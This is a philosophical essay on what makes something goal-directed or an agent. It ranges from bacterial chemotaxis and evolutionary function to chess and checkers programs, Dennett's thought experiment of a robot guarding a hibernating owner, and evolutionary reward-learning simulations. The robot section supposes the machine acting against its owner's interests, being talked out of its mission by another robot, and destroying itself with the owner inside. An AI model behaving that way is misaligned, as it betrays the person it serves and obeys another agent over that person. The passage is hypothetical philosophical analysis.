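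The bacterium has two possible actions, running on and tumbling. It chooses between them by comparing the present with the past, and nothing in it works out where a run or a tumble would lead. It therefore lacks what McCarthy called simple free will, which a chess program has because minimax compares the results of moves it hasn't made yet. But in both systems, much the same machinery can serve opposite goals. Reversing the scores makes a chess program play to lose, and a rising concentration of a repellent makes the bacterium tumble more, so it ends up swimming away.

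### More attractant, food, survival or reproduction?

A cell that swims towards aspartate gets more attractant. Since aspartate is food, the cell also gets fed, which helps it stay alive and divide. Its behaviour therefore fits at least four goals, and to tell them apart we need a case in which it serves some but not others. The synthetic compound α-methylaspartate is similar enough to aspartate to bind to the same receptor, but *E. coli* can't use it as food. The cells swim towards it anyway. Bacteria also swim towards natural signals from their hosts and surroundings that they can't metabolize, as *Structural basis for ligand recognition by a Cache chemosensory domain* points out.

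In these cases the circuit tracks the attractant rather than food. It doesn't track survival or reproduction either, because no receptor responds to the risk of death or to the number of descendants. But survival and reproduction help explain why bacteria have the receptor. Ancestors that swam towards aspartate left more descendants, because aspartate usually was food, and so the receptor spread. Leaving descendants was the *selection criterion*, the standard that determined which variants natural selection kept. A bacterium could meet it by responding to the right chemicals, without representing survival or reproduction.

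The programmers of a minimax chess program want it to win, and the program represents winning as a number that it uses to choose its moves. Reproductive success explains why the bacterium's circuit exists, but the circuit uses only concentrations. "The goal of survival and reproduction" may therefore name a selection criterion and not a goal of the organism. If so, we should compare the program's goal of checkmate with the bacterium's goal of more aspartate, which is not obviously more special than winning at chess. That makes it harder to argue that the bacterium is an agent because its goal is special.

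Survival is not quite the selection criterion either. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so intensely in the breeding season that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding and die soon afterwards. They live longer if researchers keep them away from females. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) pointed out that we can tell whether mating this way is adaptive only by counting offspring.

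The mismatch between attractants and food has limits, however. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* cites several studies in which the strongest attractants were also the nutrients that bacteria preferred to consume. *E. coli* also has a receptor called Aer, which, according to *Bacterial aerotaxis*, responds to the energy level inside the cell, and this is closer to a measure of how well the cell is doing. In another species, *Azospirillum brasilense*, chemotaxis depends much more on metabolism. According to *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, it isn't attracted to imitations of its attractants that it can't metabolize, and when experimenters block its metabolism of one attractant, it stops responding to that attractant but still responds to others. *A. brasilense* can fairly be said to swim towards usable food, though even here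 nothing in the cell needs to represent survival.

### Okasha on three ways of attributing goals

In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) distinguished three contexts in which biologists attribute goals. They use the word "goal" differently in each, so whether *E. coli* has a goal depends on which use we mean.

In the middle of the twentieth century, biologists and philosophers tried to say what makes living processes goal-directed, from the growth of an embryo to the migration of salmon. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought that an evolved program guides such a process to an endpoint. The philosopher Ernest Nagel defined goal-directedness by behaviour: a goal-directed system can reach the same endpoint by different routes (plasticity) and gets back on course after a disturbance (persistence). *E. coli* seems to qualify on either account. Okasha rejects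 both, because genes depend too much on their surroundings to be a program in Mayr's sense, and because behaviour alone doesn't settle which endpoint is the goal. He thinks a more promising approach is to look for an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. Without something like that, "goal-directed" may only group together processes that remind us of people pursuing aims.

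Such a state is hard to find in *E. coli*. The methyl groups might represent the recent concentration, but nothing represents a concentration that the cell is trying to reach. The circuit reliably restores only the cell's usual rate of tumbling, and few people would call that the bacterium's goal.

Researchers who study animal minds use "goal-directed" more narrowly, for behaviour that comes from something like beliefs and desires. Okasha discusses a test by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. A rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then makes the reward unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, the behaviour is a habit. *E. coli* would fail a comparable test, since it keeps swimming towards α-methylaspartate even though it gets no food from it. *A. brasilense* would do better, because it stops being attracted to a chemical it can no longer use. This seems a poor reason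 to credit a bacterium with desires, which suggests that the test on its own is too easy. Dickinson also required the animal to be able to learn which action produces the reward. Okasha finds that too strict, and thinks some judgement is unavoidable.

Evolutionary biologists often write as if an organism were trying to maximize its fitness. They may say, for example, that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha doubts that the bees want anything. "Goal" here means the evolutionary function of the behaviour, and survival and reproduction are the goal of *E. coli* in this sense.

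A behaviour can have both a function and a goal, and the two can differ. Okasha borrows the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that rise and sink each day. Experimenters can make the plankton move by changing the light, so the goal of the movement seems to be a constant level of light, but its function is probably to avoid predators. The bacterium that swims towards imitation aspartate is a similar case.

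### The case for calling survival a goal

Failing to reach a goal doesn't show that one never had it. A thirsty person who walks towards a mirage wants water, and a bacterium that swims towards α-methylaspartate might be pursuing food. The analogy is imperfect because the person will turn back on finding only sand, while *E. coli* has no comparable way to discover its mistake. Selection will favour better receptors if the imitation becomes common enough, but that changes the population and not the goals of any one cell.

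Goals also depend on the timescale. A cheetah's goal could be to catch prey or to produce offspring, and Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, consider both descriptions equally legitimate. They propose that something is a candidate for having goals only if it can maintain itself and reproduce when placed at random in its normal environment. A bacterium can, but a single human gene can't, because it needs a particular place in a chromosome. This is a reason to look for goals in whole organisms, but it doesn't show that survival is their goal, because Bourrat and Barron chose to consider only survival and reproduction, and they leave open whether a bacterium represents anything at all.

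Okasha has a better argument, which is that goals belong to the whole organism, whereas functions belong to its traits. Attributing a goal to an organism therefore implies that its traits work together, which he calls *unity of purpose*. *E. coli* swims towards aspartate and away from poisons, and it switches on the genes for digesting lactose when lactose is available and glucose is scarce. Listing these aims separately leaves out that each helps the cell to leave descendants. The shared aim also has some predictive value. We might expect bacteria that become able to digest a pollutant to evolve an attraction to it, and apparently some have.

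The claim that an organism has unity of purpose is substantive because it can be false. When a parasite called the lancet liver fluke infects an ant, the ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the parasite, which needs to get into a sheep, but does nothing for the ant. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that destroys all the sperm carrying a Y chromosome. The variant spreads even though it leaves the fly with far less sperm. A biologist who assumed that everything these animals do serves their own reproduction would misunderstand them.

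So talk of survival and reproduction as an organism's goals describes a real pattern, even if the organism doesn't represent them. But the parts of a chess program also work together towards a goal, which is winning. If unity of purpose is a reason to treat the bacterium as an agent, it is also a reason to treat the program as one.

### Does selection explain goals or supply them?

Okasha thinks that when evolutionary biologists talk of agents, they are mostly using a useful "as if" description. Others think that organisms are literally agents. The biologist Sonia Sultan and her colleagues, for example, describe agency as a living system's capacity to help itself persist and function by regulating its own activities.

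James DiFrisco, a theoretical biologist, and Richard Gawne criticized this movement in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*. They recognize two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains. The other depends on mental representations and exists only in some animals with complex nervous systems. They conclude that yeast, ferns and mammals have nothing in common that is left for "agency" to explain. They argue that if we call *E. coli*'s switch from glucose to lactose a choice, we will struggle to deny that a heated liquid makes a choice when it switches between patterns of flow.

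They also argue that persistence and plasticity are not enough to make an outcome a goal. Multicellular organisms tend to die, whatever their starting point and despite many disturbances, but death isn't their goal. This is a strong objection to inferring goals from behaviour alone. But their own proposal, that we can understand an organism's goals as outcomes that enhance its fitness, has a related weakness. Detecting aspartate, reaching it and digesting it all enhance the bacterium's fitness, and although selection explains why it does all three, that doesn't determine which one is the goal.

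The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, accused DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. He argued that agency is something for biology to explain, not meant as a rival to natural selection. Selection "delivers" the capacity for goal-directed behaviour, much as it delivers vision, and we still need optics and neuroscience to understand vision. Selection may explain why foxes chase hares, but a fox that isn't very hungry, or has young to look after, may let the hare go. An account of agency would explain how the fox weighs these things.

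Ball is right that an evolutionary explanation doesn't replace an account of the mechanism, but DiFrisco and Gawne accept this too. They think natural selection and ordinary research into mechanisms together leave nothing for agency to explain. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether a general word for such mechanisms is useful. Ball compares "agency" to "photosynthesis", which is also a label for many molecular events.

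He concedes that how we can identify a goal an organism fails to reach is a good question, and answers that we can look at the processes that govern its movement. One of his examples is a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, which is a poor choice because phages can't propel themselves and reach their hosts by drifting. An earlier survey, *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (Ball, 2023), has a better example, a 1950s film in which a white blood cell follows a zigzagging bacterium and finally engulfs it. In *E. coli*, however, the process that governs movement responds to aspartate, so his method supports the modest goal of getting more attractant better than it supports the goal of survival.

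Ball's 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine describes one view on which agency is the ability to set and act on similarly modest, *proximal* goals, which concern what to do right now. A hare, for example, doesn't have the goal of escaping a particular fox until that fox appears. DiFrisco told Ball that the claim that organisms devise their own goals is untestable unless they can report their mental states. Sultan also responded to the critique, saying that agency in her sense involves no conscious desire and that its existence is a testable hypothesis.

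A chess program also acquires proximal goals as circumstances change. For example, attacking a particular knight becomes a goal only when the opponent moves it to a vulnerable square. Ball would probably answer that the program's overall goal came from someone else. In the 2023 survey, he attributed only "pseudo-agency" to programmed robots, because a designer imposes their goals. But he also holds that evolution introduces the goals of organisms, so the parity argument applies to his view unless something else makes those goals the organisms' own. The usual proposal is that organisms' goals are their own because organisms maintain themselves.

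### Goal-directedness without agency

Ball and his critics mostly assume that goals make organisms special. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, think that goal-directedness is common and that agency requires something more. They adopt Nagel's criteria of persistence and plasticity and explain them by *fields*, larger structures that surround a thing and guide it. A dung beetle uses polarized light in the sky to roll its ball straight away from the dung pile, and it gets lost when experimenters block its view upwards with a small shield. They count a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed too, because gravity directs it to the bottom.

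The rock has next to no agency because it controls no part of itself. For Babcock and McShea, agency is self-direction, which needs a hierarchy in which larger structures guide the smaller parts within them. *E. coli* has a little agency because the cell controls its flagella. A beetle has more, and a person has far more.

This view oddly implies that a bacterium has *less* agency in a food gradient than when it swims about aimlessly, because in the gradient its surroundings partly guide it. Babcock and McShea accept this, and add that a bacterium that stays outside the gradient is "fully agential" but starves. They think organisms do best by giving up some agency to their surroundings. Their view separates agency from success at staying alive more sharply than anything in Okasha or Ball. It also departs from the definition of an agent as something that selects among actions in pursuit of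 a goal, because the bacterium has more agency when it is doing less to pursue a goal.

DiFrisco and Gawne would object to treating agency as a matter of degree. They point out that the ancestors of birds couldn't fly "to a lesser degree", and that saying they could wouldn't explain how flight evolved. That is a fair warning about explanations, but internal control seems to come in degrees in a way that flight may not.

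Babcock and McShea's account doesn't depend on what the goal is or whether the system is alive. They attribute some agency to a hurricane because its rotating winds shape the eye and the wall of cloud around it. Whether a computer running a chess program has the right kind of hierarchy for agency would depend on how its parts control one another, not on whether the program plays to win or to lose.

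## A robot built to keep its sleeping owner alive

Philip Ball argued that programmed robots have only "pseudo-agency" because a designer imposes their goals. Scientists were already debating this in 1960 about machines that played checkers.

### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers programs

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He pointed to programs that learned to play checkers. Such a program scores each possible play on weighted factors, such as pieces gained and mobility. Every so often it stops playing and works out which weights best fit the games it has won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who programmed it.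 Wiener concluded that these machines show originality and partly escape their makers' control. He compared their owners to a Roman who wants his Greek slave to be both intelligent and subservient, though the slave can't be completely both.

Arthur Samuel had written a program of this kind at IBM. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than its programmer. It needed only the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of factors that might matter. It didn't need to be told how much each factor mattered, or even whether a factor was good or bad. Yet Samuel rejected Wiener's conclusion. In his reply, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will", and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's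 or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

Wiener was right that Samuel couldn't have put in the weights, because he didn't know them. But Samuel was right that the aim came from him. Learning could change how the program played in ways that surprised him, but it never changed the aim of winning. That doesn't mean the aim was only his. If a father teaches his daughter to love chess, her love of chess comes from him but is also her own.

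Samuel wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and human actions are as mechanical as a machine's. He evidently expected readers to find both absurd. He held to his view for decades. Samuel (1981) quoted Wiener's early remark that the dangers of machines are not those of "an independent will and purpose" and called it still valid. Daniel Dennett accepted something close to the second alternative. He thought that human purposes also come from a mechanical process, but he didn't think this made them an illusion.

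### Derived and original intentionality

Philosophers usually discuss Samuel's point in terms of *intentionality*, which means being about something, as a map is about a city. A map's intentionality is *derived*, because its lines stand for streets only thanks to the people who make and read it. *Original* (or intrinsic) intentionality doesn't come from anyone else. John Searle used the distinction to argue that computers can't think. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (Nanay, 2006) summarizes his argument as the claim that a computer's intentionality depends on its programmer's, while ours is intrinsic.

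The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle about artefacts. Dennett once suggested that they discuss a simple case of error, a vending machine that accepts a metal slug as a coin. Fodor replied at once that the case was irrelevant because a vending machine has only derived intentionality.

In the example Dennett developed, a machine built to accept US quarters makes a mistake when it accepts a slug, but only because its owners want quarters. Panama used to mint its quarter-balboa on the same metal blanks as the US quarter, and vending machines can't tell the two apart. If a soft-drink company in Panama picks the machine because it detects quarter-balboas, then accepting a US quarter becomes the mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

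Dennett described a chess computer in the same terms when he put the case for a view he opposed, that such a machine is only our tool or toy. The computer has the "artificial, derived" goal of defeating its opponent, and perhaps of concealing what it "knows". Some of its states represent the board, and others represent possible continuations. Dennett called the case against the computer a persuasive theme rather than an argument. He agreed that the computer's goal is derived, but he thought our goals are derived too.

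The chess computer is a less convincing example than the vending machine, whose "goal" changes whenever its users want something else. If the owner of a chess program starts wanting it to lose, the program will go on winning until somebody rewrites the scores. People gave the program its goal, but that goal no longer depends on what they currently want.

### The capsule and the robot

Dennett's main thought experiment concerns a far more capable artefact. In it, you want to experience the 25th century, and you can live that long only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need protection and energy for more than 400 years. Your children and grandchildren will be dead long before the end, and you can't assume that more distant descendants will care about you.

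You could build a fixed installation in a place with plenty of sunlight and water, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. You instead put the capsule inside a giant robot, which can move away from danger and look for new sources of energy. Dennett pointed out that both strategies exist in nature, the first in plants and the second in animals.

The robot's only purpose is to keep you alive, and a bad move is one that makes it less able to do so. You will be unconscious and unable to steer it, so it has to recognize energy sources, anticipate threats and make new plans when circumstances change. If other people have had the same idea, their robots will compete with yours for energy, water and lubricants, so yours should be able to work out when to cooperate and when to form an alliance. To do all this, it will almost certainly have to monitor its own internal states,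 and it will be able to report on them and have opinions about what they mean.

The robot will also form subsidiary goals, based on its own assessment of its situation and what would help preserve you. Some of these may become century-long projects, and some may be unwise despite your best efforts as a designer. It may even act against your interests. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission for some other cause, and it might destroy itself with you inside.

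According to Fodor and Searle, as Dennett understood them, the robot still has no original intentionality. It doesn't really plan or decide anything, but only behaves *as if* it did, because all its purposes come from its role as your protector. (Fred Dretske, another philosopher in the dispute, thought that its states could acquire meanings of their own once it had learned from experience.)

### From the robot to ourselves

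Dennett took the next step from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who argued in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that organisms are machines for preserving genes. Dawkins called us "robot vehicles" (quoted in Today in Science History). He also explained why such a vehicle must make decisions, by comparing genes with a chess programmer. There are far too many positions for the programmer to store a reply to each, so she has to prepare the program in advance with a mixture of specific knowledge and general advice about strategy, then leave it to play on its own. Genes must also prepare the body in advance, because they affect it by controlling which proteins it makes, and this is much too slow to help an antelope that has just seen a lion. The antelope needs a nervous system that is already in place and can react without further instructions.

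So the robot occupies a middle position between the chess program and the organism.

| | Chess program | Robot | Organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What designed it** | Programmers | Its owner | Natural selection |
| **What the design serves** | The programmers' purposes | The owner's survival | The spread of genes |
| **Why it must select its own actions** | Nobody can list every position in advance | The owner is asleep | Genes act too slowly |

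Dennett's inference from the robot to ourselves can be set out in four steps.

1. If a design process shaped something to serve an end outside it, that thing's purposes are only derived, however sophisticated it is.
2. The owner designed the robot to keep the owner alive, so the robot's purposes are only derived.
3. Natural selection shaped human beings in ways that preserve their genes.
4. So human purposes are only derived too.

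Anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable can reject the first step, but then they can no longer use the robot's origin to show that its purposes are merely derived. Dennett accepted the conclusion. He thought that a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper, and that the meaning of both depends on their role in a larger scheme of purposes. But he also called our intentionality real, so he thought intentionality could be both derived and real, and he could say the same of the robot's.

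Dennett was surprised when other philosophers dismissed this. In *Postscript, 1994* (Dennett, 1994), he protested that the biology was not even controversial, since nobody disputes that our bodies are the products of a design process that tracks the "interests" of genes. That is fair about bodies, and Fodor and Searle accepted Darwin's explanation of organs such as the heart. They disputed the further claim that the process that designed our brains also determines what our thoughts are about.

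Searle can answer Dennett's argument in a way that Samuel, who argued from the programmer's role, cannot. In his 1980 paper against thinking computers, Searle allowed that an artefact could think if somebody built it with a nervous system sufficiently like ours. He held that thinking depends on the causal powers of the brain, whether or not the thing had a designer. He can therefore reject the first step and still deny that the robot has any purposes of its own, because it merely runs a program. Dennett's argument doesn't refute this objection, but the objection is no longer about where the robot's goal came from.

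### A designer with no foresight

The robot's owner wants to live until 2401 and plans accordingly, but genes don't want anything. Dennett admitted that it would be embarrassing to derive our purposes from theirs, since literal purposes would then depend on metaphorical ones. He answered that genes only benefit from the design, and that natural selection, or "Mother Nature", does the designing. It can favour a trait for one reason rather than another even though nothing in the process represents that reason. Hearts, for example, spread because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise. Similarly, a newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason for this, since the other chicks would compete for food, but the cuckoo surely doesn't know it.

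Fodor thought this made the comparison hopeless. In *Deconstructing Dennett Darwin* (1996), he argued that the intentionality of minds is quite different from anything that evolutionary adaptation provides. Dennett, in his reply *Granny versus mother nature* (1996), described Fodor as objecting that selection contains no representation and so can't ground a theory of intentionality. He answered that Fodor had missed the main attraction of Darwin's idea, which is that it explains how living things came gradually from non-living ones and can explain in the same way how meaning came from things that had no meaning. If every purpose had to come from an earlier purpose that somebody represented, there could never have been a first one.

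This is a good answer to the claim that selection *couldn't* have produced minds with purposes, but it doesn't show that those purposes are derived in the way a map's meaning is. "Derived" might mean *borrowed*, in which case the source must have meaning itself, or it might just mean *produced by a design process*. A map's meaning is borrowed from the people who use it. If selection represents nothing, our purposes can't be borrowed from it. Fodor could therefore accept that evolution produced our purposes and still call them original.

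The robot is also hard to group with the map. Nobody is awake to interpret its states, and its representation of a water source is useful because it guides the robot to water. The owner's wishes explain why the robot has such states, but they no longer affect how the robot uses them. If the robot's purposes are also "derived" only in the sense that a design process produced them, the comparison with organisms holds, but then their being derived is no reason to deny that the robot has purposes of its own.

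Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, also tried to narrow the gap between selection and engineers. He agreed that selection has no foresight and can only filter the variants that happen to arise, but he pointed out that some engineers are dull and habit-bound, and adopt a good solution only if it happens to occur to them. He saw only differences of degree between such an engineer, a brilliant one and natural selection. This seems to overlook that even a dull engineer can reject a bridge on paper because it would fall down, whereas selection eliminates a design only after some organism has lived with it and left fewer descendants. That looks like a difference in kind, because the engineer considers something that hasn't happened, but it is a difference between the designers and not necessarily between their products.

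### What exactly did selection select for?

Fodor later raised a related objection. In a passage quoted on the blog Unspeak, he pointed out that there is no Mother Nature, and that we should be able to replace a scientific metaphor with a literal statement if we have to. We can do this for hearts. Saying that selection favoured hearts *for* pumping means that variants that pumped better left more descendants because they pumped better. The thumping came along with the pumping and made no difference to how many descendants they left.

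It is harder to say what selection favoured when two descriptions have always gone together. A frog snaps at flies, but it also snaps at a lead pellet tossed past it. Selection may have favoured a detector of flies, or a detector of small dark moving things, most of which were flies. Dennett thought that in cases like this there may be no fact of the matter, and he was prepared to say the same about human thoughts. If he is right, comparing ourselves with artefacts leads to the unwelcome conclusion that we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean. Dennett suspected that this was why so many philosophers resisted the comparison.

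The philosopher Ruth Millikan shares Dennett's view that minds are products of selection, but thinks it implies less indeterminacy. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, argued that what selection favoured a trait for is mostly determinate, though vague in places. We may lack evidence about the history, but that doesn't make the history indeterminate. This also matters for attributing goals. On Dennett's view, there may be no answer to whether *E. coli*'s sensors are for detecting aspartate or food, whereas Millikan's view implies that there probably is one, at least within limits, even if nobody can discover it.

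Millikan also gives a reason to treat selection and programming alike. She argues that when something has behaved rationally so far, we expect it to continue because we assume that it was designed to, either by natural selection or by something that selection itself designed, such as a programmer. In the same way, if you could see only a small part of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks on it looked like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, you would expect the rest of the sheet to look like the rest of Stockholm only if you thought that someone had drawn a map. On this account, the design of a chess program and the design of an animal support our predictions in the same way.

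She adds that designs are specific, so a machine that plays good chess may have no tendency to keep itself away from harmful magnetic fields. This is a helpful warning about the robot. We are inclined to credit it with much more than a chess program because Dennett stipulates that it can do much more, not because it has a different kind of source.

### Can selection explain an individual's traits?

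Nanay doubts that Dennett's comparison is biologically sound. If a computer's intentionality is derived, its programmer's design explains it. If ours is derived in the same way, natural selection must at least partly explain it. But according to the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, selection doesn't explain why any individual has the traits it has.

A small family illustrates Sober's reasoning. An organism has two offspring. One has a useful trait because of a mutation, and the other lacks it and dies young. The survivor has a daughter, who has the trait because it arose by mutation in her mother and she inherited it. Her uncle's death had nothing to do with it, and selection contributes only deaths like his. It removes organisms without giving the remaining ones any of their traits.

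Karen Neander replied that this overlooks *cumulative* selection, in which one change builds on another. Suppose a useful organ requires two mutations, and each occurs in one birth in a million. If only ten organisms in each generation are born with the first mutation, the second will occur in one of them about once in 100,000 generations. If selection has spread the first mutation until a million are born with it in each generation, the second will occur in one of them about once per generation. Selection didn't cause the second mutation, but it made an organism with both far more likely. Neander accepted that non-cumulative selection has no such effect. Nanay's example of non-cumulative selection is a pool of clay crystals in which the fastest-growing type crowds out the others but never changes.

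Sober could respond that this explains why organisms with the organ exist, but that each of them still got it by mutation or inheritance. I think Dennett can accept this, because Dennett needs selection to explain why there are creatures with purposes at all, not why a particular person is one of them. Nanay agrees that a population-level explanation would be enough. He thinks Sober's point about elimination threatens even that explanation, but Neander's reply is strongest here, since without cumulative selection a complicated organ would probably never have arisen in the population.

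Nanay objects in this paper that Dennett relies on a very controversial claim, and he describes Neander's side of the debate as rather shaky after later replies by Sober and Denis Walsh. But he doesn't claim that Sober is right. In other work he has defended the view that cumulative selection can explain adaptation when resources are limited. Scarcity might matter because, if food is short, the uncle's death leaves more for the mother, and without it the daughter might not have been born. So the objection shows that Dennett had more to defend than he acknowledged, but not that his comparison fails.

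### From "selected for" to "has the function"

Nanay's second objection applies even if selection helps to explain our traits. Something can help to explain a fact without the fact being derived from it. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say its colour is derived from his care with the coffee. He argues that when we call a computer's intentionality derived, we mean that the programmer's work is *sufficient* to explain what the computer is supposed to do.

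The function of an artefact is easy to explain. Someone designed a corkscrew to open bottles, so opening bottles is its function, even if it is never used. If a factory makes thousands, the design of that type of corkscrew gives each one its function. Selection, however, acted on my ancestors' hearts and not on mine. To conclude that my heart's function is to pump blood because selection favoured their hearts for doing so, we have to assume that my heart is the same type of thing as theirs. Nanay considers three ways to justify this assumption and rejects all three.

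- **Function.** Hearts are whatever has the function of pumping blood. But the function of my heart is what we were trying to explain, so this is circular.
- **Structure.** Hearts share a certain shape and arrangement. But a fish's heart has one auricle and a frog's has two, and a malformed human heart is still a heart.
- **Descent.** Two organs are of the same type if the genes behind them are copies from a common line. But an eagle's wing descends in this way from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, and a wing is not a foreleg.

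One could restrict the third option to *recent* ancestors, but Nanay thinks this makes the account circular again, because what counts as recent depends on function. The eyes of the eagle and of the amphibian do belong to the same type, although their common ancestry is as remote as that of the wing and the foreleg. The only relevant difference he finds is that selection kept favouring eyes for the same thing, while it began to favour forelimbs for something new.

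There seems to be a way around this ingenious objection. We can say that the wing and the foreleg are the same type of trait, a forelimb, whose function changed over time. Biologists already compare them as forelimbs. The function of an eagle's forelimb is then whatever selection favoured forelimbs for over, say, the last several thousand generations of its ancestors. The number is somewhat arbitrary, and the answer will be vague while a function is changing, but the rule isn't circular. To apply it, we need to know which organs descend from which and what selection favoured in the ancestors, but we don't need to know the function of this eagle's wing beforehand.

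Descent matters for artefacts as well. A corkscrew too badly bent to open a bottle is still a corkscrew because of how the factory made it. If being copied from a design is enough to make it a corkscrew, it is hard to see why being copied from ancestors couldn't similarly make something a heart. But a factory's design specifies what the copies are for, and no gene does.

Nanay concludes only that Dennett's argument doesn't prove that computers' intentionality is like ours. He doesn't conclude that it is different, or that computers can't think. His test is about functions, and the robot's function can differ from its goal. After another robot has persuaded it to pursue a different cause, its function may still be to protect its owner, but it is no longer trying to do that. The designer's work doesn't fully explain the new goal, because we also need to know what the other robot told it.

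### Are the robot's choices its own?

If Dennett's comparison survives these objections, programming and natural selection are alike in the way that matters. Getting its goal from an outside process would then not be enough to stop a system's choices from being its own, unless it also stopped our choices from being ours. Samuel would need to add to his reason for calling the machine's intentions the programmer's.

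Parity of source would not show that the robot's choices *are* its own. Someone like Jerry Coyne, who thinks that nobody's choices are up to them except in a trivial sense, can accept the comparison and conclude that the robot's choices are no less its own than ours are. Parity of source also would not show that the robot and a chess program should be judged the same way. The robot has opinions about its own states and may come to reject its mission, so a coherentist about autonomy could say that it makes its own choices and that a conventional chess program doesn't, even though people designed both.

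The robot also differs from us in having an owner whose purpose it was built to serve. We have no such owner, because genes and natural selection are not persons. This difference matters if a choice is one's own only when it doesn't merely carry out *someone else's* purpose. Critics of parity between the robot and us can accept everything Dennett says about selection and still insist on this difference.

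I doubt that the difference matters much by itself. If the owner died in the capsule after fifty years and the robot didn't notice, the robot would go on finding energy and avoiding danger exactly as before, although it could no longer be serving anyone's purpose. It would be strange if its choices became its own on the night the owner died. A critic could answer that what matters is whose purpose originally shaped the robot, and the death didn't change that. But the owner only wanted to survive and had no idea what the robot would do in any particular year, unlike a designer who intends one specific act. The more the robot has to work out for itself, the less it seems right to describe a given choice as *merely* carrying out the owner's purpose.

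Every step of the argument about derived purposes would still apply if the capsule held a painting instead of a living owner, and the robot had to keep it undamaged until 2401. The robot would still need energy, alliances and plans that last a century, and another robot could still talk it out of its mission. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the goal being survival. Guarding the capsule demands more independence than playing chess because the world outside is less predictable than a chessboard, whatever the capsule contains.

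## Simulated creatures whose goals were produced by selection

In a computer simulation, researchers can let selection shape the goals of simple creatures and record every generation. No such record exists for the evolution of *E. coli*'s attraction to aspartate. Researchers can also use simulations to compare goals produced by selection with goals that were programmed, without also comparing living things with machines.

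### An inherited standard for learning

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) built an early simulation of this kind to find out whether creatures could learn if natural selection was the only feedback. Learning usually needs a signal of success or failure, and nothing in their world supplied one, so the creatures had to inherit it.

Each creature has two small neural networks. The *evaluation network* turns what the creature senses into a single number measuring how good its situation is. The creature inherits this network, sometimes with mutations, and keeps it unchanged for life. The *action network* turns the same sensations into a movement. It also starts from inherited values, but experience changes it. A move becomes more likely in similar situations if the evaluation rises after it, and less likely if the evaluation falls.

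The original publication omitted many details and gave no statistics, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world with every setting specified in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. It is a grid of 100 by 100 squares with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. A creature senses a plant as 0.5 from four squares away and as 0.67 from three. If its evaluation network gives plants a positive weight, a step towards the plant raises the evaluation, and the creature learns to approach plants.

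If a mutation gives carnivores a positive weight too, the creature will learn to approach them in the same way, and by its own standard it will be doing well. Each attack takes away a tenth of its full health, so it will probably die young. Selection leaves fewer creatures like it in later generations but never corrects the creature itself.

Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together kept populations alive better than either did alone. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulation and ran 4,000 populations of each type for up to 2,000 steps. They also found that the combination worked best, though their detailed results were less favorable to evolution.

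| Type of creature | Average steps before the population died out |
|---|---|
| Learns and evolves | 1,075 |
| Learns but does not evolve | 1,015 |
| Does neither (fixed networks) | 905 |
| Moves at random | 864 |
| Evolves but does not learn | 837 |

Combining evolution with learning added only 60 steps to the result of learning alone, and evolution alone did worse than no adaptation. Perhaps 2,000 steps was too little time for selection. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of weighted rules helped more, adding about 200 steps to the best result. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the inherited evaluation, because the creatures that evolve inherit their starting actions too.

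Still, the design clearly separates a selection criterion from a goal. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe each creature's objective as surviving for as long as possible, but the learning rule uses only the change in the creature's evaluation. Survival and reproduction determine which evaluation networks remain in the population. The programmers specified that a creature dies when its energy reaches zero and needs 60 units to reproduce, but they didn't program the creatures to evaluate plants as good.

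### Which reward function is best?

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto 2009) supplied a general theory of how an inherited standard relates to fitness, which Ackley and Littman had lacked. The paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act so as to collect as much numerical *reward* as it can over time. A *reward function* specifies how much reward each situation brings. Reinforcement learning theory normally takes this function as given, but Singh and his colleagues asked where it comes from.

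They start with a learner A, a set R of possible reward functions, and a range of environments. When A spends its life in environment *e* with reward function *r*, the result is a history, h(A, r, e). A fitness function F gives every history a score. The best reward function is then:

r* = argmax over r in R of E[ F(h(A, r, e)) ]

E is the average over environments, and "argmax" means the *r* that makes this average highest. The learner tries to collect *r*. Only the process that chooses between reward functions uses F.

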